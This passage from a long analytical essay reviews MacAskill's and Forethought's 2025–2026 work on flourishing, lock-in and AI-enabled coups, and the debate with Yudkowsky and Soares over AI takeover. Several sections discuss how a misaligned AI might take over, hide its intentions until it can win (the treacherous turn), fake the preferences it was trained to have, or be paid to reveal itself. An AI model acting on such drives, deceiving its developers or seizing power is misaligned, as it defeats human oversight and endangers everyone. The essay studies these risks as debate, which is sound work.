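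MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China, while neither knows which of them will win, could agree to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence. They think a country should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. If, for example, value rises with the square root of resources, the guarantee is worth about 45 per cent as much as having all the resources, and the gamble is worth 20 per cent as much. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

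A leader who cares mainly about dominating the other side would prefer the gamble to the deal. Both sides would also need some way to stop the winner from breaking its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a commitment credible is very hard, though they hope AI could help.

People can also influence what kind of help superintelligence gives. A company has to decide, for instance, what its AI should do if a president orders something that may violate the constitution. Governments could make it easier for civil servants to use advanced AI, and developers could build tools that check arguments or make forecasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse favor these measures because better decisions would help with many challenges at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

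They also want people to agree in advance on a sign that the explosion has started, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Those researchers could refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines, but they would have to organise soon, because they will lose most of their influence once AI can do their jobs.

A riskier proposal is to make the explosion less sudden by starting it earlier. Faster work on algorithms now would leave fewer easy improvements for AI to find later, so progress at its fastest might be slower. But nobody knows how capable AI has to be before it can sustain its own progress. Trying to spread the explosion out might just bring it forward, leaving less time for everything else on the list.

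How much effort the other challenges deserve depends partly on the chance of takeover. In the interview, MacAskill put this at between 1 and 10 per cent, counting all existential risk from AI. If the chance of takeover is 10 per cent, humans still face the other challenges in 90 per cent of futures. At 70 per cent, they face them in only 30 per cent, so work on them is worth about a third as much, other things being equal. MacAskill said he had talked to people who put the risk at 70 per cent and still supported his agenda, because so few people were working on it.

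## The renewed case for improving values and institutions, 2025–2026

How much effort people should put into problems besides takeover depends on how good the future would be if humans kept control of AI. In *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argued that this future would probably fall far short of what people could achieve. He concluded that improving the futures in which humanity survives ("Flourishing") deserves roughly as much priority as avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment and other near-total losses ("Surviving"). In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a summary he wrote for Forethought when the series launched, he went a little further and suggested that flourishing should perhaps be the main focus.

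### Survival times value

The argument starts from a simple model:

expected value of the future = S × F

S is the chance that humanity survives this century, and F is the expected value of the future if it does. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), the technical companion to the essays, measures value from zero, for the extinction of all life from Earth, to 100 per cent, for a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It defines failing to survive as an event that all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A takeover by AI systems that then build something almost worthless therefore counts as a failure to survive, even if some humans live through it.

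MacAskill illustrates the model with 80 per cent for S and 10 per cent for F, which he says are close to his own views. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best feasible future. Eliminating every risk to survival would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Increasing F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating all the risk.

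There is more to gain from flourishing than from survival whenever F is lower than S. Posting on LessWrong as wdmacaskill, MacAskill pointed out that because he puts F at 10 per cent or less, this part of his argument only needs existential risk to be below 90 per cent. He added that the argument gets a lot weaker as the risk rises.

The same calculation works with the older estimates from MacAskill and Ord.

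| Estimates | S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2025 | 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| MacAskill, 2022 | 96% | 1% | 0.04 points | 95 points | about 2,400 |
| Ord | 83% | 50% | 8.3 points | 41.7 points | 5 |

The 2022 row uses the risks in endnote 2.22 and rounds MacAskill's "less than 1 per cent" up to 1 per cent. Ord's row uses his 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe, and counts half of the futures without a catastrophe as nearly the best possible and the other half as worthless.

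MacAskill has moved somewhat closer to Ord's position since 2022. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), its arguments led him to raise his estimate of F to about 10 per cent, and closer analysis then lowered it to between 5 and 10. His estimate of existential risk has also risen. On LessWrong he put it a little below 20 per cent, partly because it covers every near-worthless future, not only extinction. Both changes favour work on survival. The series therefore makes a weaker numerical case for flourishing than the endnotes of *What We Owe the Future*, although it argues the point at much greater length.

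### How one number reverses the priority

Even on Ord's figures, there is five times as much to gain from flourishing as from survival. But people may still do more good by working on survival if they know more about how to improve it.

Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so the two considerations roughly cancel, but with ranges this wide they might not. If flourishing is 10 times more neglected but 100 times harder, the value of working on it falls by a factor of ten. On Ord's estimates, survival then becomes the better use of effort by two to one. If Ord kept his other estimates but accepted the 1 per cent that MacAskill gave for F in 2022, the ratio in the last column would rise from 5 to 495. Flourishing would then be the better use of effort by about fifty to one, even after the tenfold reduction.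 So two people who agree about the risk of takeover can still disagree about whether preventing it should come first.

Forethought argues that flourishing is neglected because people already want protection from catastrophe, but hardly anyone would pay to make sure that distant galaxies are put to good use. The United States government values a life at about $10 million when it assesses safety measures. At that rate, a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country is worth over a trillion dollars to Americans. Forethought doesn't expect anyone to spend this much, but it expects people to demand more protection as the dangers become obvious.

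The same lack of interest makes flourishing hard to work on. A single company or foundation can fund alignment research or stockpile protective equipment, but rules about the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space need governments to agree. New fields also take years to become useful, and superintelligence might arrive first. Forethought therefore thinks this work is more promising if AGI is at least three years away.

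The most persuasive reply is that AI safety once looked just as hopeless. Ten years earlier, there were few organisations to work for or donate to. People made the subject more tractable by founding some and by working on small versions of the problem in existing systems. This precedent is encouraging, but AI safety has the advantage of appealing to most people's desire to survive.

Forethought adds an argument from the economist Phil Trammell that the worlds people save from catastrophe may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. On average, F is 10 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is the badly run one. The expected value of the future they have saved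 is then only 1.9 per cent, about a fifth of the average. The numbers are invented, and the effect can go the other way. For instance, if AI software can become enormously more efficient, takeover may be more likely, but a world that avoids it could also produce more of whatever is valuable.

### Why the target might be narrow

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a pleasant world they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a world could still miss most of the value it could have achieved.

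A future society might make moral mistakes, such as giving digital beings too few rights or too many. Someone who thinks only conscious experience matters would see a world of friendship and achievement as a waste of resources that could have produced bliss, while someone who values friendship and achievement for their own sake would think a world of blissful machines had lost almost everything. These mistakes might not bother the inhabitants, who might even have designed their children to be content.

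In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. The average future is thus only about 6.5 per cent as good as an excellent one, although a typical factor is halfway to its maximum. The 6.5 per cent figure falls within MacAskill's range for F but doesn't support that range, because it depends on the number of factors, which nobody knows. With two factors, the average future would be about 26 per cent as good as an excellent one.

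Moorhouse and MacAskill also examine several families of moral theory and find most of them "fussy", meaning that few likely futures come close to the best. If value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Other theories put an upper limit on value, low enough that a common-sense utopia gets most of the way to it. But if these theories count good and bad things separately, one star system's worth of bad things can remove more than half the value of a galaxy-spanning civilisation. The remaining theories subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. They are less fussy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find them implausible for other reasons, such as a tendency to favour extinction.

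Moorhouse and MacAskill's measure of value has consequences that many readers will reject. On this measure, a future is worth 10 per cent of the best if it is as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Anyone who wouldn't give up common-sense utopia for a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction must therefore value that utopia at more than half the best. They admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive, but think the arguments from moral theory outweigh the intuition. For readers who trust the intuition more, F could be much higher and the case for flourishing much weaker.

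A future worth a small fraction of the best need not be bleak, though the argument can also be misread that way. In April 2026, Tremlett invited EA Forum members to discuss the series with Moorhouse (*Better Futures Highlight Week*, 2026). According to a comment in *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, a world with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could still be vastly better than ours.

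### Whether people would aim at it

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether future people would work out what is good and then try to bring it about. If they did, a good future could be likely even if very few possible futures are good. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, for example, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

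Moorhouse and MacAskill think people agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable partly because these things help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to decide what to use them for, and they may disagree. People also have good reasons to conform. For example, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the federal government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And few people have thought about ethics for long, so their views may move further apart as they think more.

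Past moral progress gives some hope, but much of it came from people who protested against their own mistreatment. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital beings designed to enjoy servitude. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, though people who begin with different values might still reach very different conclusions, and some might not want the advice.

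Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a very good future is for some people to aim at what is best and bargain with everyone else. For example, someone who mainly wants a comfortable life near home could trade a claim to distant galaxies for something nearby. This would require many people to have something to bargain with, so it matters a great deal who holds power when the bargaining starts.

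### How a choice could last

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill responds to the objection that improving values and institutions now matters little in the long run, because later generations could undo earlier mistakes. He thinks the main causes of historical change could end soon, because people will gain more control over the future and face fewer disruptions. History has changed constantly so far, but he compares it to a ball on a roulette wheel, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot.

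Institutions enforced by AGI would provide some of the control, as *AGI and Lock-in* describes. Those in power might also live indefinitely, either as digital minds or through medicine that stops ageing. They could choose the values of the beings who come after them, and even make their own values permanent. A religious zealot might choose to be unable to doubt his faith, and a party loyalist might make her loyalty irreversible to prove that it was sincere. Social pressure could push ordinary people to lock in opinions that everyone around them approves of.

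Meanwhile, there would be fewer surprises. Once people had invented nearly everything they could, new technology would stop upsetting the existing order. Better forecasting would prevent many of the mistakes and natural disasters that have brought down past regimes. Foreign rivals might disappear if one power came to dominate the world, or become harmless if defence became much easier than attack. If star systems are as easy to defend as he and Moorhouse had suggested, the first division of space could be permanent. It could also come soon after an intelligence explosion, because launching small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach might take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

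A ruler wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its position for 10 years, uses that time to find a way to stay in power for another 20, and then does the same for another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. It works only if the regime gets safer at each step. If the chance of failure stays at 10 per cent, the regime has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten steps and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of surviving ten steps, and that figure hardly drops with further steps. It is an open question whether any real government could keep halving its risk, but the example shows how the decisive moment could come well before permanent lock-in is possible.

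MacAskill also argues that human extinction would matter less to the long-run future than longtermists usually assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if we didn't at around 50 per cent. If both chances are one half and independent, there is a 25 per cent chance that human extinction leaves our region empty. Preventing extinction would then be worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears, assuming that the replacements would be as good as we are. The claim that only extinction has predictable effects on the distant future therefore depends on assumptions about alien civilisations.

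### What changed after 2022

*What We Owe the Future* had already suggested that AGI could make values permanent, and MacAskill put the probability of lock-in this century above 10 per cent. In 2025 he was still not confident, but he called such lasting effects "reasonably likely" within our lifetimes. He cited forecasts on the website Metaculus of a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045, and he considered explosive technological and industrial growth more likely than not. He expected uncertainty about the future's value, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover.

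He also uses the intelligence explosion to answer Hanson's question about how any single power would come to dominate the world. He now relies on Bostrom's argument that a small lead can become decisive in a fast takeoff, and he applies it mainly to countries and alliances. In 2019 he had doubted the broader scenario that this argument is part of.

The strength of this answer depends on the speed of the explosion. On LessWrong, MacAskill's best guess was that fully automating AI research would produce three to five years of progress, at current rates, in one year. He gave much larger explosions a probability of 10 to 20 per cent. At his best-guess pace, a six-month lead would equal 1.5 to 2.5 years of progress at today's rate, which is a large advantage but perhaps not enough to subdue a nuclear power. A rapid build-up of factories and robots could add to that advantage, so his case for a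 dominant power depends on industry as well as software.

### People who use AI to take over

AI-enabled human takeover would lead naturally to lock-in, because it would give a few people the means to entrench themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a separate paper for Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups*, on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Obedient AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to help.

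MacAskill's essay focuses more on what happens afterwards. During an intelligence explosion, governments would have good reasons to build surveillance systems, since terrorists might otherwise get new weapons. But the same systems would also protect whoever was in charge. A ruler who expected to live for thousands of years would gain far more from keeping power than any past dictator could, and would have superintelligent advice on how to do it.

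MacAskill thinks people living under a permanent dictatorship would more likely support it sincerely than secretly dissent, because the regime would have designed them to support it. The regime would not need the surveillance of the police state most people picture, since its citizens would be certain never to rebel.

MacAskill expects a dictator to rule worse than an average person would, since people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictator would also face little pressure to justify himself to anyone who disagreed, and would have nobody left to bargain with. But a dictator might choose to reflect, or to give power back. MacAskill therefore thinks dictatorship would make a bad future more likely, but not certain.

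He supports the claim that people would try to entrench themselves with a long list of purges, from the crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars in southern France to Stalin's Great Terror. These purges are good evidence about motives but poor evidence that anyone would succeed, because rebellion, the leader's death or foreign armies ended most such regimes. The Khmer Rouge, for example, held Cambodia for less than four years. The argument that AI would remove these limits remains theoretical.

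The risk of human takeover also complicates the usual advice about misaligned AI. Concentrating AI development in one carefully guarded project might make it easier to go slowly and test each system, but it would also put whoever controlled the project in an excellent position to seize power. MacAskill has warned against making that tradeoff carelessly. Forethought notes that many people worry about autocracy in general but very few work on preventing military coups that use AI, and it considers such work plausibly the most effective way to reduce the danger at present.

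### Cotton-Barratt's objection

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi challenged the view that existential risk should be the sole priority for longtermists. They argued against Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, under which people acting for the good of everyone should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

They imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would eliminate this risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian rule and make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable. If a future in which humanity survives without such a government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Following maxipok would still mean choosing the world government, despite its lower expected value.

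The principle would hold if nearly all futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, since only large changes in value would then be possible. MacAskill and Assadi think this is unlikely. Different groups may end up controlling different parts of space, and some would use their share better than others. The total value of the future could then fall anywhere between worthless and excellent, and a slight shift in how space is divided would change it slightly.

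Forethought's model uses Owen Cotton-Barratt's work on comparing problems. On the EA Forum, he objected that this is an argument against too strong a version of the principle. He thinks most lock-ins that predictably make the future worse would leave it less than 10 per cent as good as it would otherwise have been. They would therefore already count as existential catastrophes, and people working on existential risk would have reason to prevent them.

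In MacAskill's model, the comparison between survival and flourishing depends heavily on whether bad lock-ins count as existential catastrophes. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is an 80 per cent chance of avoiding extinction and AI takeover. Nine in ten of the surviving futures get locked into something worth 1 per cent of the best future, while the tenth stays open and reaches 91 per cent. If the lock-ins count as survival, S (the chance of survival) is 80 per cent, F (the expected value of the future given survival) is 10 per cent, and flourishing offers 36 times as much potential gain as survival. If they count as existential catastrophes, the same expectations about the future give an S of 8 per cent and an F of 91 per cent, and survival offers more than 100 times as much potential gain as flourishing.

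In that example, Cotton-Barratt and MacAskill would want much the same work on values and institutions, even if they called it different things. They would disagree in practice about lock-ins that do moderate damage, such as the world government that causes a 5 per cent loss. Cotton-Barratt accepts that such cases exist, including the one where a good civilisation and a bad one each get half the universe, but he expects them to be less common. Neither he nor MacAskill has a way to count them. If thousands of independent groups settle space, the result may also be an average that small reforms today could not change much.

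Cotton-Barratt's other objection was that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so cases where it fails don't refute it. He wanted evidence that another rule would guide people better. Preventing catastrophe has an advantage here, because governments that agree on little else can still agree to avoid one, while it is harder to get them to agree on which values should shape the future.

### Proposals in 2026

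MacAskill tries to avoid that difficulty with the idea of viatopia, which he introduced in the *Better Futures* series and discussed in a separate essay in January 2026. Viatopia is a state of society from which people could find their way to a very good future without knowing beforehand what that future looks like. He suggests that in such a society existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful thought. Most of the 2026 proposals fit this aim because they deal more with who makes decisions and how than with what those decisions should be.

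One group of proposals concerns AI character, the values and dispositions that developers give their systems. MacAskill and Davidson published *The importance of AI character* in March 2026, followed six days later by *AI should (sometimes) be proactively prosocial*. The case for this work goes back to *Better Futures*, where MacAskill wanted advanced AI to have good, reflective values and also to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or switch it off. According to Forethought, a superintelligence with well-chosen values might still produce a decent future if people lose control of it, and might steer them away from a catastrophic lock-in if they keep control.

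This partly answers Piper, who thought values would hardly matter if nobody could set an AI's goals. The values developers aim for might still have some influence on a system that doesn't fully share them. But her objection stands if training fails so badly that the system's goals have nothing to do with what its developers intended.

In January, MacAskill also published papers on international AGI projects, including one with Hadshar on AGI and world government and another on a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February, he argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor building it. Several governments would presumably find it harder than one to turn the technology against everyone else.

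Yet a successful coalition might become the dominant power that MacAskill worries about. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* he expects that a country or alliance with such a lead would probably try to protect it permanently. Hanson made a similar complaint in 2022 about institutions meant to prevent lock-in. MacAskill and Assadi propose safeguards such as distributing power within the institutions that govern AGI and having major treaties expire unless countries reauthorise them. These would help only if members could still leave or refuse when a treaty came up for renewal.

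Forethought also suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. It thinks current decisions about asteroid mining could set precedents for much larger ones, and that sensible rules might meet little resistance now because so few people care about the subject. That will change once companies or governments expect to make money from distant resources.

*Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness*, which MacAskill and Moorhouse published on 26 March 2026, is part of the same effort to turn an abstract argument into practical work. Such work was needed because MacAskill himself had called tractability the strongest argument against the whole approach. On LessWrong, he said he kept changing his mind about whether to speed up or slow down AI development, though he leaned towards thinking that going faster for the moment would be mildly good, partly because society would notice the danger sooner.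 He still wanted people to have the option of slowing down later, and thought that how an intelligence explosion happens, and who governs it, matters much more than when it begins.

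## The dispute over how likely takeover is, 2025–2026

MacAskill's case for working on more than survival gets weaker as existential risk rises, and one of his arguments holds only if the risk is below 90 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the risk is higher than that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, is entirely about takeover. They argue that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and that governments must stop companies everywhere from building one.

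### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make AI. Engineers adjust an enormous quantity of numbers until a modern system does well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to know what drives the system. They therefore describe AI as "grown" rather than "crafted". The same contrast came up in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with Soares.

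Training rewards behaviour, and many different drives can produce the same behaviour. In one of the book's examples, an AI learns to paint a barn red. It might end up caring about red barns, or it might like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its trainer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution, which gave people drives that led them to have children. Once people were clever enough, they invented contraception and satisfied many of the same drives without having children.

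Yudkowsky and Soares think a much smarter AI would find new ways to satisfy whatever drives it had, and that few of those ways would involve keeping humans around. On their account, the AI would have reason to get rid of people, who use resources and might interfere. They think humans would lose such a conflict as surely as a person would lose to the best chess program, even though nobody could predict the moves.

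They want a treaty that concentrates and monitors the world's AI chips and outlaws research that makes AI more capable. Governments would have to be willing to destroy data centres that broke the rules.

Much of this resembles *Superintelligence*, but Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident. Bostrom described how a takeover could happen without forecasting one, while they treat it as the predictable result of continuing AI development on its current course.

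They don't need longtermism to make this case. If the argument is right, everyone now alive will die, so a reader who cares only about her own children has enough reason to support a ban. Alexander had recommended this kind of appeal in 2022.

### MacAskill's objections

MacAskill reviewed the book briefly on Twitter. He called the risk of takeover "enormously important" but was disappointed because he had expected a stronger version of the authors' arguments.

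One of his objections was that the book relies on a sharp break between today's AI and superintelligence. If there is such a break, what people learn from current systems may be of little use with superintelligence. If progress is more gradual, researchers can test each generation of AI in many situations, correct what goes wrong and use that generation to help study the next. Human evolution included no tests of how people would behave once they had contraception, but developers can look for this kind of failure in advance.

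A forum commenter replied that nobody can test an AI in the situation that matters most, where it really could take over. This objection restates Bostrom's treacherous turn. Gradual progress helps only if some dangerous systems show their intentions before they can take over, or if researchers find another way to detect those intentions.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours in February 2026, MacAskill said that writers ten years earlier had often imagined AI going from below human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, taking almost everyone by surprise. He thought there was already evidence against part of this picture, because AI had been at human level in many ways for quite a while without surpassing people in everything. But he still took seriously the possibility of a very large jump, which he had accused the book of assuming.

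He also objected to the proposed ban. He thought it was extremely unlikely to happen and, if governments carried it out badly, might do harm by letting slower companies catch up with the leaders. He worried that it would distract people from more practical work.

### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a long reply. He thought MacAskill was fairly content with how AI companies were behaving and opposed to government monitoring of computing power. He also argued that it would be hard to be more than 90 per cent confident in everything that has to go right for a race to superintelligence to end well, and that the remaining chance of ruin, at least 10 per cent, is an intolerable risk to take with the whole world.

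MacAskill answered that he didn't hold most of these views. He wanted governments to have more ways to intervene, including monitoring, and he thought it would be extremely valuable to be able to slow AI development later. He admitted that he had worded his sentence about computing power poorly and that the review had not conveyed how crazy he found the situation. But he pointed out that he had not been arguing against a 10 per cent chance of ruin, because the book did not argue for that figure.

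Before MacAskill answered, Bensinger had discussed the dispute with Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who also thought the book overconfident. Bensinger accepted that he had probably misread MacAskill, but thought that MacAskill had played down his worries and that most readers of the review would make the same mistake. Based on what Shlegeris told him, Bensinger thought he and MacAskill mostly agreed that the companies were wildly irresponsible, that governments should get very involved and that the world might need a slowdown or a halt. He considered these points much more important than the exact size of the risk. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to build the book around near-certain death, so critics were entitled to respond to that.

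MacAskill worried that the book might lead readers to neglect easier measures, or to decide that a ban will never happen and give up. They might also support putting all AI development under one authority, which would make it easier for somebody to use AI to seize power. He described talking to a person who took takeover seriously and was rich enough to double the philanthropic money going to AI safety. This person assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI, thought the idea was dumb, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that this was largely because of an article Yudkowsky had written for *Time*. This is one anecdote, and the same article may have led somebody else to take AI risk seriously. MacAskill said he was fairly agnostic about whether the authors' message did more good than harm.

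### Whether partial measures add up

MacAskill wants people to try "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little. The choice between this approach and campaigning for a ban depends less on the size of the risk than one might expect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign for a worldwide ban has a 1 in 100 chance of success and would remove the whole risk if it succeeded, while the same effort spent on partial measures would reduce the risk by a tenth. If the risk is 5 per cent, the campaign lowers it by 0.05 percentage points on average and the partial measures lower it by 0.5. If the risk is 95 per cent, the reductions are 0.95 and 9.5 points. The partial measures do ten times as much good in both cases. The campaign does more good only if the partial measures would reduce the risk by less than a hundredth, which is close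 to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

Somebody could in principle put the risk of takeover at 10 per cent and still think that only a ban would help, but MacAskill remarked that he didn't know anyone with that view. People who think that only a ban would help also think that takeover is nearly certain, because the reasons for thinking so are also reasons for thinking that ordinary alignment work will fail.

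In his answer to Bensinger, MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that all the available work would be insufficient, including work done with the help of AGI itself. One forum user responded by asking how a collection of small measures could delay AGI by decades or produce an AGI that doesn't kill everybody. Another doubted that the measures would bring the risk below 50 per cent, and asked why anyone should be confident that the work would be enough. MacAskill has the easier claim to defend, since he only needs the measures to help somewhat. But his critics worried that the risk would remain far too high, which could happen even if the measures reduced it by a tenth.

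MacAskill disagrees with the book about both how likely takeover is and what policy should be, mostly because he disagrees with it about whether people can learn to control a superintelligence by studying weaker systems.

### Offering an AI a deal

One of MacAskill's partial measures depends heavily on gradual progress. In the 2026 interview, he imagined a misaligned AI that could try to seize power but would have only a 50 per cent chance of success. People could offer it a guaranteed payment to cooperate or to reveal that it is misaligned.

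This would be very expensive if the AI valued every extra dollar equally. MacAskill supposes that the world economy is worth about a quadrillion dollars. An even chance of controlling all of it would then be worth $500 trillion to the AI, so no realistic offer would tempt it. He therefore suggests training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. He and the philosopher Elliott Thornley are working on a version called constant absolute risk aversion, in which an AI's attitude to a given bet doesn't depend on how rich it already is. A standard formula for this is

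utility = 1 − e^(−x/k)

Here x is the money the AI gains, and k determines how quickly further money loses its value. If k is $1 billion, a 50 per cent chance of gaining the whole world economy has a utility of almost exactly 0.5, the same as a guaranteed payment of about $690 million. The AI would therefore prefer any larger guaranteed payment to a takeover attempt with those odds. Even if the attempt had a 99 per cent chance of success, the AI would accept about $4.6 billion instead. With sums of a few thousand dollars, it would behave almost as if it weren't risk-averse, so the training need not make it much less useful to a business.

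No affordable payment would satisfy an AI that was certain to win. The plan can therefore work only if there is a period when AI systems are strong enough to rebel but unsure they would win. If AI jumped suddenly to superintelligence, there would hardly be such a period.

The AI would also have to believe it would be paid. Developers often put AI systems in fictional situations to see how they behave, so an AI might reasonably suspect that the offer was another test. MacAskill suggests setting up an independent organisation to honour such deals, and a phrase that companies promise never to use when lying. He admits the scheme might fail if an AI merely pretended to have the preferences its developers had trained into it. An AI that rewrote itself many times might also lose its risk aversion.

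### When to slow down

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he would "definitely" want to slow down once AI was doing AI research, a period he expects to be both the fastest and the most dangerous. By then researchers could use AI to help study the generation of systems just before the dangerous one, and governments would have had more time to notice what was happening.

He opposed an immediate halt to new training runs because Chinese companies, Meta and xAI would catch up with the leaders, leaving more companies in the race when training resumed. Companies could also keep stockpiling chips during the pause, so if anyone broke it, progress might suddenly be faster than before. He thought limits on the supply of chips were more promising, though they would have some of the same problems.

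MacAskill found the leading companies "surprisingly sensible", though by the low standard of Exxon's response to climate change. He also thought many easier measures had a better chance. For example, the United States could require each leading developer to have a constitution that sets out how its AI should behave, and to give the government strong evidence that the AI obeys it and has no hidden goals.

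MacAskill's plan to slow down later also has a weakness, because companies will have the most money at stake, and probably the most political influence, when he wants them to stop. He agreed that governments should prepare beforehand by tracking chips, and he imagined the United States and China bringing some of their chips to Switzerland and destroying them together. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably welcome such preparations, but they want governments to use them now.

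### What MacAskill's estimate is now

In 2022, MacAskill put the probability of misaligned AI takeover this century at about 3 per cent. In March 2025 he gave 80,000 Hours a range of 1 to 10 per cent for existential risk from AI. He repeated that range in his answer to Bensinger, adding that the figure depended on what exactly one meant. The 2026 interview contains no new figure. His stated estimate has barely moved, since 3 per cent lies well inside the later range.

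In his answer to Bensinger, he also mentioned a range of 1 to 40 per cent, which described a broad outlook he shares with several other researchers. He said he was more optimistic than they were.

MacAskill now expects transformative AI much sooner, which could by itself raise his total estimate to almost 9 per cent, on the figures Lifland drew from the 2022 book. If his best guess is still 3 per cent, he must have become more optimistic about what happens when transformative AI arrives. His range is too wide to tell whether his best guess has risen or he has become more optimistic.

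In forum comments from 2026, MacAskill wrote that if humanity lost control to AI, the chance that the species would survive past 2100 was more than 50 per cent, and perhaps 80 per cent or more. He reasons that an AI civilisation would need almost none of its resources to keep people alive, since all of current civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. In his view, humans would survive if even a small fraction of the AI systems cared slightly about them, whether from nostalgia, scientific curiosity or an earlier promise. A 3 per cent chance of takeover and a 20 per cent chance that takeover leads to extinction give a 0.6 per cent chance of extinction by this route.

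This disagrees with the book's title, but it may not comfort many people, because an AI might keep a few thousand humans for study and still kill the rest. However, MacAskill thinks that in most such scenarios people would feel fairly fine about having lost control. That claim is much more optimistic, and it needs more support than the point that keeping some people alive would take few resources.

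A philosophy blogger who shared MacAskill's broad outlook reviewed the book and estimated a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone. He multiplied the chances that people build superintelligence (90 per cent), that ordinary training fails to align it (30 per cent), that better methods fail too (30 per cent), that no near miss leads people to shut it down (40 per cent), and that it could then defeat humanity (80 per cent).

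The third number looks low. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than people hoped, so better methods should be more likely to fail too. If this number is raised to 60 per cent, and the chance that no near miss stops the AI is raised to 70 per cent, the total is about 9 per cent. The blogger himself was uneasy that people he respected had much higher estimates, including Shulman at 20 per cent and Lifland at about a third. Lifland's estimate was close to the 35 per cent he gave in 2022.

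| Who | When | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | 2022 | Takeover this century | about 3% |
| MacAskill | March 2025 | Existential risk from AI | 1–10% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | September 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods | close to 100% |
| The blogger | After the book | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | 2.6% |
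| Shulman, according to the blogger | After the book | Catastrophe from AI | 20% |

The estimates don't all cover the same event, but that explains little of the gap. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that somebody builds superintelligence. Under the same assumption, the blogger's figure rises only to 2.9 per cent.

### Bostrom on the best time to build superintelligence

In 2026 Bostrom published *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on how long to wait before building it. He adopted a person-affecting view, which counts only benefits and harms to people who exist, so the loss of all future generations carries no weight. He compared developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive today will die of something and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

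On this view, people should accept very high risks. Suppose an average person has 40 years left to live but would have 1,000 with the help of superintelligence. A gamble that either kills her at once or gives her the 1,000 years is then worth taking if the chance of death is below 96 per cent.

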